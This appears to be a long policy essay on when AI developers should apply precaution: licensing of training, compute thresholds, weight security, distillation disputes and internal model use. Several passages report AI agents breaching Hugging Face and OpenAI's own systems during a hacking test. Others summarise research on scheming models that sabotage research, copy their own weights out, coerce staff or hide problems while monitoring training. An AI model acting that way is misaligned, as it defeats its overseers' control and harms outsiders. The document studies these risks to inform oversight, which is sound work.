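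A pilot without failures is therefore weak evidence of safety. If *n* independent conversations pass without a failure, the developer can rule out only failure rates above roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After a million such conversations, the true rate could still be three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. It could be even higher, because this calculation assumes that later users will resemble the first ones, and developers usually choose their first partners because they trust them.

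Statistical methods can estimate the worst failures from a smaller sample, but they are not yet reliable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested one method on eleven models, using the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven. Testers can also concentrate on inputs likely to cause failures, although the same paper warns that provoking severe failures may be dangerous.

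For catastrophic harms, a developer should base decisions about expanding access mainly on tests of what the model can do, not on counts of incidents. Testers can find out whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon before anyone has made one. A good safety record while a model is hosted is also limited evidence that publishing its weights would be safe, because that record comes from use with the safeguards still in place.

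### When wide use follows within weeks

A frontier model can reach the public within weeks of its training, before some of the evidence about it is available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that large studies of whether a model helps people cause harm can take months, while new models appear from week to week. It proposes using past studies to learn how benchmark scores relate to harmful help, then estimating each new model's danger from its scores. Researchers would run a new human study as a spot check, or when the estimate passed a set threshold.

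Speed can ease parts of the dilemma. A hosted model may be only a few weeks old when the first evidence from public use arrives, and withdrawing it is still fairly easy because few customers depend on it. Frequent releases also keep the evidence from the previous model recent. OpenAI's results suggest that this evidence is a good guide to a modest update.

It is a much worse guide to a leap like Mythos Preview, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. The developer can often recognise such a leap from its own tests once the model is trained. It could then release modest updates on the usual schedule and hold back a model that scores far above the forecast until the slower studies are finished. Competition, which Collingridge counted among the obstacles to changing course, makes waiting harder, because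 rivals may release two or three models in the several months a study takes.

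## Should training a frontier model require permission?

Tarnbeck could start pre-training Alder in March without asking anyone. Under a licensing scheme, it would first need a regulator's approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes "approval regulation" as a scheme in which a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that show it is safe. Alder does not yet exist in January, so the regulator would have to judge Tarnbeck's plans, security and results with earlier models instead.

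### How approval before training would work

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes how an approval requirement could develop from lighter duties. Companies would at first only notify the government of a large training run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do.

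Developers would need permission to train a model above a compute threshold, since nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. Belfield uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which governments would raise over time so that it affected only a few models.

Tarnbeck's application would be a safety case for the training run, covering the expected capabilities and risks, the protection of the weights and the plans for testing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. Independent assessors could comment before the regulator decided. The run would go ahead only if the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low enough. This is the strong form of precaution, because Tarnbeck bears the burden of proof.

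Smith suggests that the US regulator could be part of the Commerce Department, which administers export controls on advanced chips, part of the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets, or a new agency created by Congress. Any of them would have to act quickly and would need technical staff, most of whom now work in industry and universities.

The regulator would also need to know whether anyone was training a model in secret. Belfield proposes that auditors receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. One method is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, without revealing to the auditor what the chips are computing. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. Inspectors could then visit to check whether anyone had tampered with the equipment. The government could halt a run that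 broke the rules, penalise the developer and the data centre, and refuse the developer further access to advanced chips. Halting a run need not destroy the work already done, since training can resume from the latest saved copy.

Different companies could need the separate licences that Smith describes. Microsoft, for example, would need the data centre licence, and OpenAI would need the other two. A single licence for the model's whole life makes the developer think about release from the beginning. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval regulation would be lawful in the United States, and that one of its advantages is that developers would have to make a safety case for release before starting development.

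Alder shows the weakness of that arrangement. A case for release written in January would have described a model with modest hacking skills, and that description would have been out of date by July. Separate approvals let the regulator judge each step on the evidence available at the time. The first can cover the developer's security, testing plan and rules for stopping, and the second can cover the finished model. But by the second decision, Tarnbeck will have spent hundreds of millions of dollars and will press hard for approval.

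### Why a check at release may come too late

The best argument for acting before training is that a model can do harm even if it never goes on sale. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a hypothetical developer that creates a dangerous model by accident, or deliberately for safety research, and decides not to release it. A thief could still take the weights, or an employee could release them by mistake. The developer might also use the model internally before any release check applied.

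Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that a drug that fails its trials sits on the shelf, with little risk that anyone will seize it and use it for something else. They conclude that the case for requiring approval for models raises the question, seldom faced by drug regulators, of whether a large training run, some later modifications, or even the operation of a large data centre should need approval too.

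We now have direct evidence that a model can cause harm before release. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the agents responsible were taking a test of hacking ability. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented this breach.

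The incident is weaker evidence for refusing permission to train. OpenAI tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded they would have prevented the breach. If so, the fault lay in how the company ran a capable model during testing. An inspector could have noticed weak isolation from the internet without predicting exactly what the model could do. Approval before training therefore makes more sense as a check on whether the developer can contain whatever it creates than as a judgment of the future model, since forecasts of what a model will be able to do are often wrong.

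Containment may fail against a sufficiently capable model. CFG wants governments to define some systems as too risky to develop at all, and mentions a proposal to regulate agents that plan over long periods. The option-value argument is strong for such systems, because a developer can carry out a postponed run later but may never recover a model that has escaped. However, it is difficult to define these systems in terms that a regulator can apply to a training plan. A ban on a specified training method would be workable, but a ban on "models that could escape" would again require the regulator to forecast which models those are.

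### Where drug regulation is a poor model

Many proposals for AI licensing use the Food and Drug Administration as their example. Carpenter and Ezell explain that when a regulator requires tests and can veto a product, firms test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. Firms also have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because much of their profit will come from drugs it has yet to approve.

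These incentives depend on conditions that AI does not yet meet. A drug regulator approves a molecule that stays the same for every patient, so evidence from thousands of patients can be combined. A model changes whenever someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. It is unclear when a model has changed enough to count as a new one, or how much we can infer about one version from an incident with another.

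Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Liver damage, for example, is a common and well-studied danger, and it occurs often enough in a large trial to be measured. With AI, some harms have no reliable probability, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare safety testing to the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and AI testers may likewise miss an important failure because they did not think of it.

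Regulators would also have trouble seeing what AI companies do. Developers register drugs before testing them on people, and hospitals, research funders and outside scientists are involved in the trials. AI companies can test models privately and may not record the results. Supervision is imperfect even for medicines. One study that Carpenter and Ezell cite found that, five years after a group of drugs was approved in 2008, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study them further. By comparison, more than 60,000 government examiners oversee American banks.

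A developer could also move its work to a country with looser rules. Approval of training has an advantage here over approval of finished models, because a frontier run needs so much computing power that the data centre's owner is likely to notice it, and a run of a given size is easier to define than a model that thousands of customers have modified. But the lack of good test data is most serious before training, when there is no model to test.

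Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. European regulators, who had long asked for less evidence, later moved towards the American standard. This history suggests starting with reports and inspections, which build up the knowledge that a licensing agency would need. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst harms from AI could leave a society in conditions that are hard to escape. Drug regulators had decades to learn from mistakes, and even their worst mistakes were limited to the people who took the drug.

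### Tests and pauses during the run

A developer can also test a model during training, between a licence at the start and a check at release. Smith would make regular tests a condition of the licence. Companies have promised similar tests voluntarily. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* summarises OpenAI's first safety framework, which called for tests at least every time "effective" training computation doubled. Effective computation counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

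Testing at each doubling leaves long gaps late in a run. Suppose tests begin at 10²⁵ operations and training ends at 16 × 10²⁵, with no change in the algorithms. The developer tests at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times 10²⁵, so half of the training takes place between the last two tests, which is two months of a four-month run at a steady pace. A licence could shorten the gaps by also requiring a test every few weeks.

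Tests help only if someone has decided in advance how to respond to a bad result. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI commits to "require safeguards to sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development, irrespective of deployment plans". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this version did not yet specify the responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but was still applying these levels in September.

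OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

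OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider slowdown, prompted by Astra and the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run while it tried smaller ones. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Under the new rules, staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

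OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level. A leading developer can therefore interrupt training, add safeguards and still release a model within weeks, which weakens the claim that pauses are impractical. The episode also shows how much discretion a voluntary commitment leaves the developer. OpenAI chose the conditions for resuming and judged for itself whether it had met them. It extended the monitoring only after a model had broken into another company's systems. The Critical rating required OpenAI to add safeguards, but nothing in the framework prevented release once the company considered them sufficient.

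Later that month, OpenAI moved closer to its own licensing system. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's training safety guidelines have a colleague outside the training team look for holes in the safety case and write a "dissent report". Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alarm in time. Auditors should have enough access to check the safety case.

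The process OpenAI describes already includes most of what Belfield would ask an applicant to produce, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. A government could require the same documents and give a regulator one of the vetoes, which would add little paperwork to what OpenAI says it is already putting into practice.

### The 2023 order and SB 1047

American governments have come close to regulating training, but the two best-known attempts did not require permission. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the federal government about the training, how they would protect it and the weights from attack, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report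 them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, went further. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and tampering, ensure it could fully shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill would have prohibited either if the risk was unreasonable.

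If SB 1047 had applied to Alder, Tarnbeck would have needed its protocol and a way to shut the model down ready by March, but it would not have needed anyone's approval. The company would have made the judgement itself, and the state could have sued it for getting it wrong. The order required reporting and some testing, and the bill would have added required safeguards and a conditional prohibition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

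### Do compute thresholds catch the right models?

Newsom's objection has grown stronger as developers have found more ways, including post-training, to improve a model without a larger pre-training run. A threshold can cover post-training by counting every operation, including reinforcement learning, and SB 1047 would have covered some expensive fine-tuning separately. But counting operations does not help with changes that need hardly any computation, such as removing a model's safety training, which CFG reports researchers have done for as little as $200.

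A model can also perform better when it has more computing power at the time of use, because it can work on a problem for longer or try many solutions. The training total doesn't include this computing power. If a regulator tests Alder with little computing power for each task, it may approve a model that becomes dangerous when a customer uses a hundred times as much. The remedy is to test models with ample computing power and good tools, and to repeat the tests when much more computing power becomes available or the tools improve substantially.

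Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, is harder to regulate. Suppose Tarnbeck trained Alder with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and a rival then uses Alder's answers to train a small model with 10²⁴. The rival's training run is a hundred times below the threshold, yet its model may have acquired much of the skill that worried the regulator. A rule could also count the computation that produced the answers, but the rival may have collected them through ordinary accounts, and the regulator may never find out that it did.

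Compute thresholds are still useful because distillation copies abilities that another model already has. As long as new abilities appear first in models that need enormous computing power, a threshold will catch the first model with a dangerous skill. This gives the regulator a warning and some time before cheaper copies appear. Belfield's proposals depend on the same assumption. Belfield accepts that they would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to train frontier models across many scattered sites.

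Better algorithms also make it hard to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 0.5 × 10²⁶ in three years and will no longer need a licence. The government would have to lower the threshold to keep covering that ability, but raise it as the largest runs grow if it wants to cover only the frontier, as Belfield intends.

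OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), a commentary with the same title, reports that OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, and refers to "perplexity" as a way to measure progress. Perplexity usually means how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. It would reflect improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations would not, but it would still miss gains from tools or from longer work on each task. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits at all.

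A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers must file a plan and admit inspectors, but it doesn't reliably show which models are safe. A regulator could also impose the same duties on developers of small models that score above a set level on tests of hacking or biology. Smaller developers would then have to run a few standard tests, which is a much lighter burden than applying for a licence.

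### Would approval entrench the largest firms?

Smith warns that overly broad or complex rules could entrench a few powerful companies. Large firms have lawyers and safety teams to prepare applications, and they may also benefit from being known to the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell note that in drug regulation, a good reputation with the regulator can improve a firm's chance of approval and shorten the wait, and a newcomer has no reputation yet.

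Belfield's figures suggest that a licence for frontier training would add little to the existing barriers. Only a few companies can afford a frontier run, each does one or two a year, and compliance would cost little compared with the computing. A licence requirement would not hurt a start-up that already cannot raise the billions of dollars needed for training.

That reply holds only while the threshold stays near the frontier. If the government lowers it to keep up with better algorithms, or adds a trigger based on test results, the rules will cover companies for which applying is a serious expense. Regulators may not mind if those companies give up, because a small number of firms is easier to supervise. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation depends partly on an industry having few competitors. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, but it cannot easily bring back the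 companies the law kept out, so lost competition is another permanent harm of precaution.

A regulator could reduce this cost by publishing its criteria, committing to a deadline for each decision and charging fees in proportion to the size of the run. It could also run the standard tests itself, free for small developers. A small company would still need to understand its model and secure its computers, but it would not need a testing department as large as OpenAI's.

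## Does the risk of stolen weights call for precaution as soon as training ends?

Pre-training ends in June, and Tarnbeck then keeps Alder on its own servers for about a year before publishing the weights. If a thief copies the weights during that year, Tarnbeck cannot recall them, just as it could not after publication. A developer with weak security therefore takes on part of the risk of an open-weight release just by finishing training.

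METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* uses this argument to criticize safety policies that focus on tests before launch. METR notes that laboratories working with dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results. It also calls training "much less reversible" than deployment. A provider can end misuse of its hosted model by withdrawing it, but the weights can still be stolen after a developer stops training.

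That comparison needs a qualification, because Tarnbeck can end the risk at any time before a theft by deleting Alder, although this would waste the cost of training. Finishing a training run is therefore reversible until somebody steals the weights, which can happen without the developer noticing.

### How developers lose weights

A model's weights are stored as a computer file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The developer can't keep the file locked away, because the weights have to be loaded into chips' memory to run the model and researchers need copies to work on.

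The best-known study of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research institute. The study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each, according to a summary of the same name from Irregular, a security company run by one of the co-authors. *Picking AI's Brain*, a note on the study from the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the 38 fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code on the developer's machines and misusing existing passwords and keys.

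The study also defined five security levels, according to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state agencies, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The same agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

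*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements, says attackers at that level have expertise years ahead of public knowledge. A developer cannot hire such attackers, so it would struggle to test its defenses against them.

The levels date from 2024, and attackers have improved since. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. Defences that would have stopped a criminal syndicate in 2024 may not stop one that has a good AI agent. Nevo proposes a national programme to reach level 5.

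### What outsiders know about developers' security

Nearly all the leading developers promise to protect their models' weights. METR found measures to do so in 11 of the 12 company policies it examined in December 2025. OpenAI's policy requires suitable security controls even before launch, while a model with "High" capability is still in development.

It is much harder to find out how well these measures work. In *Security*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, the speaker says that developers' security levels are not public and offers only a personal estimate. The speaker adds that some weights are still stored on researchers' own laptops, though companies will probably confine them to data centres.

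The best public evidence from 2026 is an accident involving OpenAI's own agents. During the incident that led to the Hugging Face breach, the agents also got into OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). "Secrets" usually means passwords and access keys, which someone stealing weights would look for. The episode shows that a leading developer's internal barriers failed against a determined intruder, though it doesn't show that an outsider could have taken the weights.

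No theft of weights from a leading developer's own systems appears to have become public. Meta's first Llama model leaked online in 2023, but Meta had already given the weights to outside researchers. The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence of good security, because a spy agency would keep a successful theft quiet, and the developer might not notice it or might choose not to announce it.

### What a 2% monthly risk adds up to

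Nobody outside the companies can estimate the chance of theft with any confidence, so the figure here is only an illustration. Suppose that Tarnbeck has a 2% chance of losing Alder's weights in any month. The chance of getting through one month safely is 0.98, and the chance of getting through twelve is 0.98¹², or about 78.5%. The chance of a theft within the year is therefore

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5%

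The risk of theft looks small in any one month, but it exceeds one in five over the year that Tarnbeck holds the model privately. If the monthly chance were 0.5%, the yearly figure would be about 6%. The calculation assumes that the months are independent, which doesn't clearly favor a higher or lower estimate, because a weakness may persist until someone finds it and an improvement in security may last.

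We can add this risk to the earlier two-period example, keeping the same numbers and making each period a year long. Suppose that theft of a dangerous model causes the same loss as publication, 200, and that theft of a safe one causes none. Suppose also that the developer deletes the weights after a year if the model proves dangerous.

| Choice | Value without theft | Value with a 2% monthly risk |
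|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, publish if safe | 9 | 4.7 |
| Host now, withdraw if dangerous | 15 | 11.6 |

The risk of theft reduces the value of waiting by 4.3 (a tenth of 21.5% of 200), which is almost half. Waiting is still better than publishing, because publishing would certainly release the weights and theft is only a possibility. Theft would have to be much more likely before "someone will steal it anyway" became a reason to publish. If the chance of theft were about 4.9% a month, waiting would be worth nothing, and deleting Alder would be as good for Tarnbeck as keeping it unused.

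The risk of theft makes hosting a model less valuable, but it reduces the value of waiting to release it even more. An unused model still exposes the public to the risk of theft and gives them nothing in return. That risk is therefore a poor reason to train a model and then withhold it, and a better reason to improve security or to delay training until security is good enough.

The risk of theft is higher when several companies hold similar models. If five developers each run an independent 2% monthly risk, the chance that at least one of them loses its weights within a year is about 70%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 0.5%, that chance falls only to about 64%. If all five do so, it falls to about 26%. The public therefore benefits little when one company pays for strong security while its rivals remain easy targets, which is a reason for governments to set a common minimum.

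### Distillation copies abilities without the weights

Weight theft and distillation expose a developer at different stages, although news reports often describe distillation as theft. Someone who steals the weights has the model itself, including any "helpful-only" version without refusals, while a company that distils the model has only its answers.

Distillation requires collecting a model's answers, and so requires access to the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February, all against generally available models. Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the public. Keeping a model private is therefore a good defence against distillation, but it does not protect the weights from theft.

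A provider can also respond to distillation while it is happening, by closing accounts, checking identities or hiding the model's detailed reasoning, which is especially useful for training. These measures cannot stop someone who has already stolen the weights. But even with distillation, the provider cannot take back the answers a rival has collected, and Anthropic notes that a model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. In Anthropic's own experiments, distilled models gained dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects.

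### Did Moonshot distil Fable to build Kimi K3?

The most prominent accusation of distillation concerns Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had covertly distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful public model. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's outputs. Nobody in this dispute has alleged that Moonshot took Fable's weights.

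Moonshot had already denied rumours that K3 was a distilled copy. 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, credited K3's performance to original changes in its architecture. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had publicly criticised K3, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

A Moonshot employee replied sarcastically to Kratsios's post that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who called the accusation "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output has no copyright.

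The 15-day defence is weaker than it sounds. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, Anthropic first launched Fable on 9 June and switched it off worldwide on 12 June because of a US government order. Moonshot could also have collected Fable's answers in those days. The dates make it very unlikely that Fable contributed to most of K3's pre-training, which takes a long time, but they don't rule out its use in post-training, which can be much shorter and often relies on another model's answers.

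In September, a US government advisory on distillation by Chinese companies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) went further, stating that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Its account of Moonshot lists the American models and the skills the company allegedly copied, but contains no records an outsider could check.

Anthropic gives more detail, though about a different model. It says Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least part of the answers for training, and it attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Most of those requests went to Anthropic's Opus models, and the account of Moonshot does not mention Fable. The attempt on Fable that Anthropic does describe was by Zhipu, which gave up after Fable's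 safeguards hindered it.

China's foreign ministry called the American claims unfounded, and Moonshot did not immediately respond to the advisory, ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports. China's commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

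The evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers is fairly good, even though it comes from a competitor. In February, Fortune (2026) reported similar accusations from Anthropic, covering 16 million exchanges by Moonshot and two other companies. The public evidence that Fable in particular helped build K3 is thin, and there is no good public estimate of how much it helped.

### Would a thief do as much damage as publication?

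The worked example treated theft as being as harmful as publication, which may be too pessimistic. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, and if it does, criminals never get the model. If a theft of this kind caused a loss of 50 instead of 200, waiting would be worth 7.9, not far below its value with no theft.

But theft gives a model only to someone willing to commit a serious crime for it, whereas publication gives it to defenders and researchers as well as attackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and hands only to its army and security services. A state could use a stolen model in the same way. The thief may also publish the model later or lose it to another thief.

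A shortage of chips is a more solid limit. Amodei argues that China cannot build models more powerful than America's without American chips, because it produces too few of its own. But a thief doesn't have to train the model, and training takes far more chips than running a few copies. At one byte per parameter, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model like Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of about two dozen high-end chips. Serving millions of people or running an automated research laboratory would take many more, but a few copies might be enough to plan a cyberattack or help make a pathogen.

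Export controls therefore reduce some of the harm from theft, but they protect only weakly against harms that need little computing power. They have also failed at least once, if Kratsios is right that Moonshot obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad.

### Should security be in place before training starts?

Strict security slows research when researchers cannot copy weights to their own machines or need a colleague's approval for each experiment. It can also make it harder for outsiders to examine a model. METR, which wants more openness from developers, accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for standards that protect productivity and that developers can update.

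The two-period example suggests roughly how much delay might be worthwhile. If Tarnbeck hosts Alder, cutting the monthly risk of theft from 2% to 0.5% is worth about 2.5 units, or three months of the first year's benefit. The same reduction would be worth less for a model that is very unlikely to be dangerous, and more for one with a higher chance of causing a disaster. Giving every model Level 5 protection would waste a lot of effort.

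The end of training is too late to start building security, whatever level a developer needs. Tarnbeck saves copies of Alder throughout the run, and a copy from the last week is almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. Redesigning a data centre or vetting hundreds of employees is also difficult during the run. METR therefore recommends that developers secure their weights before they build more powerful models.

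Some valuable information exists even earlier. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how behind a model, which an employee can sometimes reveal in a short conversation. The report identifies 44 ways to attack this knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels for it. The knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories. But someone who steals only the method still has to pay for a training run.

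A developer has to choose its level of security based on a forecast, which may be wrong. Given its January plan, Tarnbeck might reasonably have prepared for theft by criminals but not by a foreign intelligence service. A rule requiring stronger security once a test detects a dangerous ability would have taken effect only in July, after the weights had been on poorly protected servers for weeks.

Tarnbeck could have reduced this problem by preparing in January for a model considerably more capable than it expected. If Alder exceeds that margin too, the company can delete spare copies, keep the remaining weights offline and suspend work until it has improved its defences. If it still cannot protect the weights, it should delete them before they are stolen, because deleting its own copies afterwards would not remove the thief's.

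## How much precaution does a developer's own use of a model need?

A frontier model can harm people who have never used it, even while its developer is the only user. METR notes that testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because their main danger is to the people who buy them. Under ordinary product safety rules, the safest period of Alder's use would be the six weeks or so after 1 September, when Tarnbeck's engineers are using it as an agent and no outsider has access. Alder could harm outsiders during those weeks even if Tarnbeck protected its weights so well that nobody could steal them.

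An employee might misuse the model. The helpful-only version of Alder is very good at finding software vulnerabilities and doesn't refuse requests, so an employee with a grudge or a debt could use it to break into a bank. The filters and account checks that Tarnbeck is preparing for the public launch won't prevent this unless they cover staff too. Senior managers are also insiders, and METR doubts that society wants a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems.

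The model might also act against its developer's intentions, which researchers call misalignment. According to METR, a misaligned agent inside a company could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) focuses on "scheming" models, which pursue unintended goals covertly and strategically. A scheming model would be better placed to pursue such goals inside its developer than almost anywhere else, because it could work on the code that trains its successors and on the systems meant to catch it. A model can also do damage without scheming. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines such cases, in which break-ins occurred during security tests.

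Even with honest staff and a well-behaved model, AI research could speed up where outsiders cannot see it. A model that does research helps build a better model, which then does research faster. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could gain great power this way before any government noticed, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions. They also expect leading companies to release less to the public, since keeping their best models to themselves may help them stay ahead.

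METR points out that a developer can end the risks of internal use by stopping it. But the model's past work remains, so internal use is easy to reverse on the first day and gets harder to reverse as the developer builds on that work. If Alder spends September writing code for Tarnbeck's next model, Tarnbeck will have to check every change before it can trust that code again, which is much easier if it has recorded which agent made which change. If it has already trained the next model on data that Alder produced, it may have to discard that model and pay for another training run.

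Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also separates reversible from irreversible threats from internal use. According to the report, a catastrophe from misalignment is more likely to come from Anthropic's own use of its models than from customers' use.

### What METR, Apollo Research and IAPS propose

In January 2025, METR proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum, and avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. It also wants them to monitor their own staff and agents, and to publish how they decide whether to build a more powerful model, though they need not publish everything about unreleased models. METR asks for much stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that the public has some assurance that companies follow their own policies.

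Stix and colleagues, writing three months later, give more detail on how a company should organise itself. They propose extending company safety policies to internal use, with tests for scheming before that use begins. Staff would get different levels of access according to need, perhaps with security clearance for the highest. One new body would oversee decisions about internal use and another would supervise that use day to day. Before internal use began, the company would describe the model's abilities and safeguards to selected staff and government agencies. It would also agree on emergency plans with governments. Stix and colleagues borrow from the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which can restrict who handles a substance long before anyone sells it.

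*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should write a risk report arguing that this use is safe. The report can usually focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. Developers would give most information about insider threats to regulators in confidence, since publishing it might help the insiders. The guide is designed to satisfy the laws and codes in California, New York and the European Union that already call for such reports.

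Of the measures described earlier, all three proposals include reporting, testing and required safeguards, but none includes prior approval, which would give an outsider the power to refuse. Stix and colleagues place their oversight bodies inside the company, though they say this reflects the scope of their work and not a view about where governments should intervene.

A risk report written before internal use begins has to rely on tests, which miss some of what daily work reveals. Tarnbeck could therefore widen internal use in steps. In the first week of September, a small team might use Alder on copies of old code, with no access to security controls or to the next training run. The company would update its risk report before giving Alder more access. METR's phrase "widespread internal usage" allows a small trial like this.

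### How much work models already do inside developers

When Stix and colleagues wrote, little was publicly known about internal use. We now have figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises them:

| Measure at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents finished without help | 23% | 46% |
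| Delegated tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents finished without help | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The higher figure is more relevant to safety, because an agent that monitors a training run could miss a problem or conceal it.

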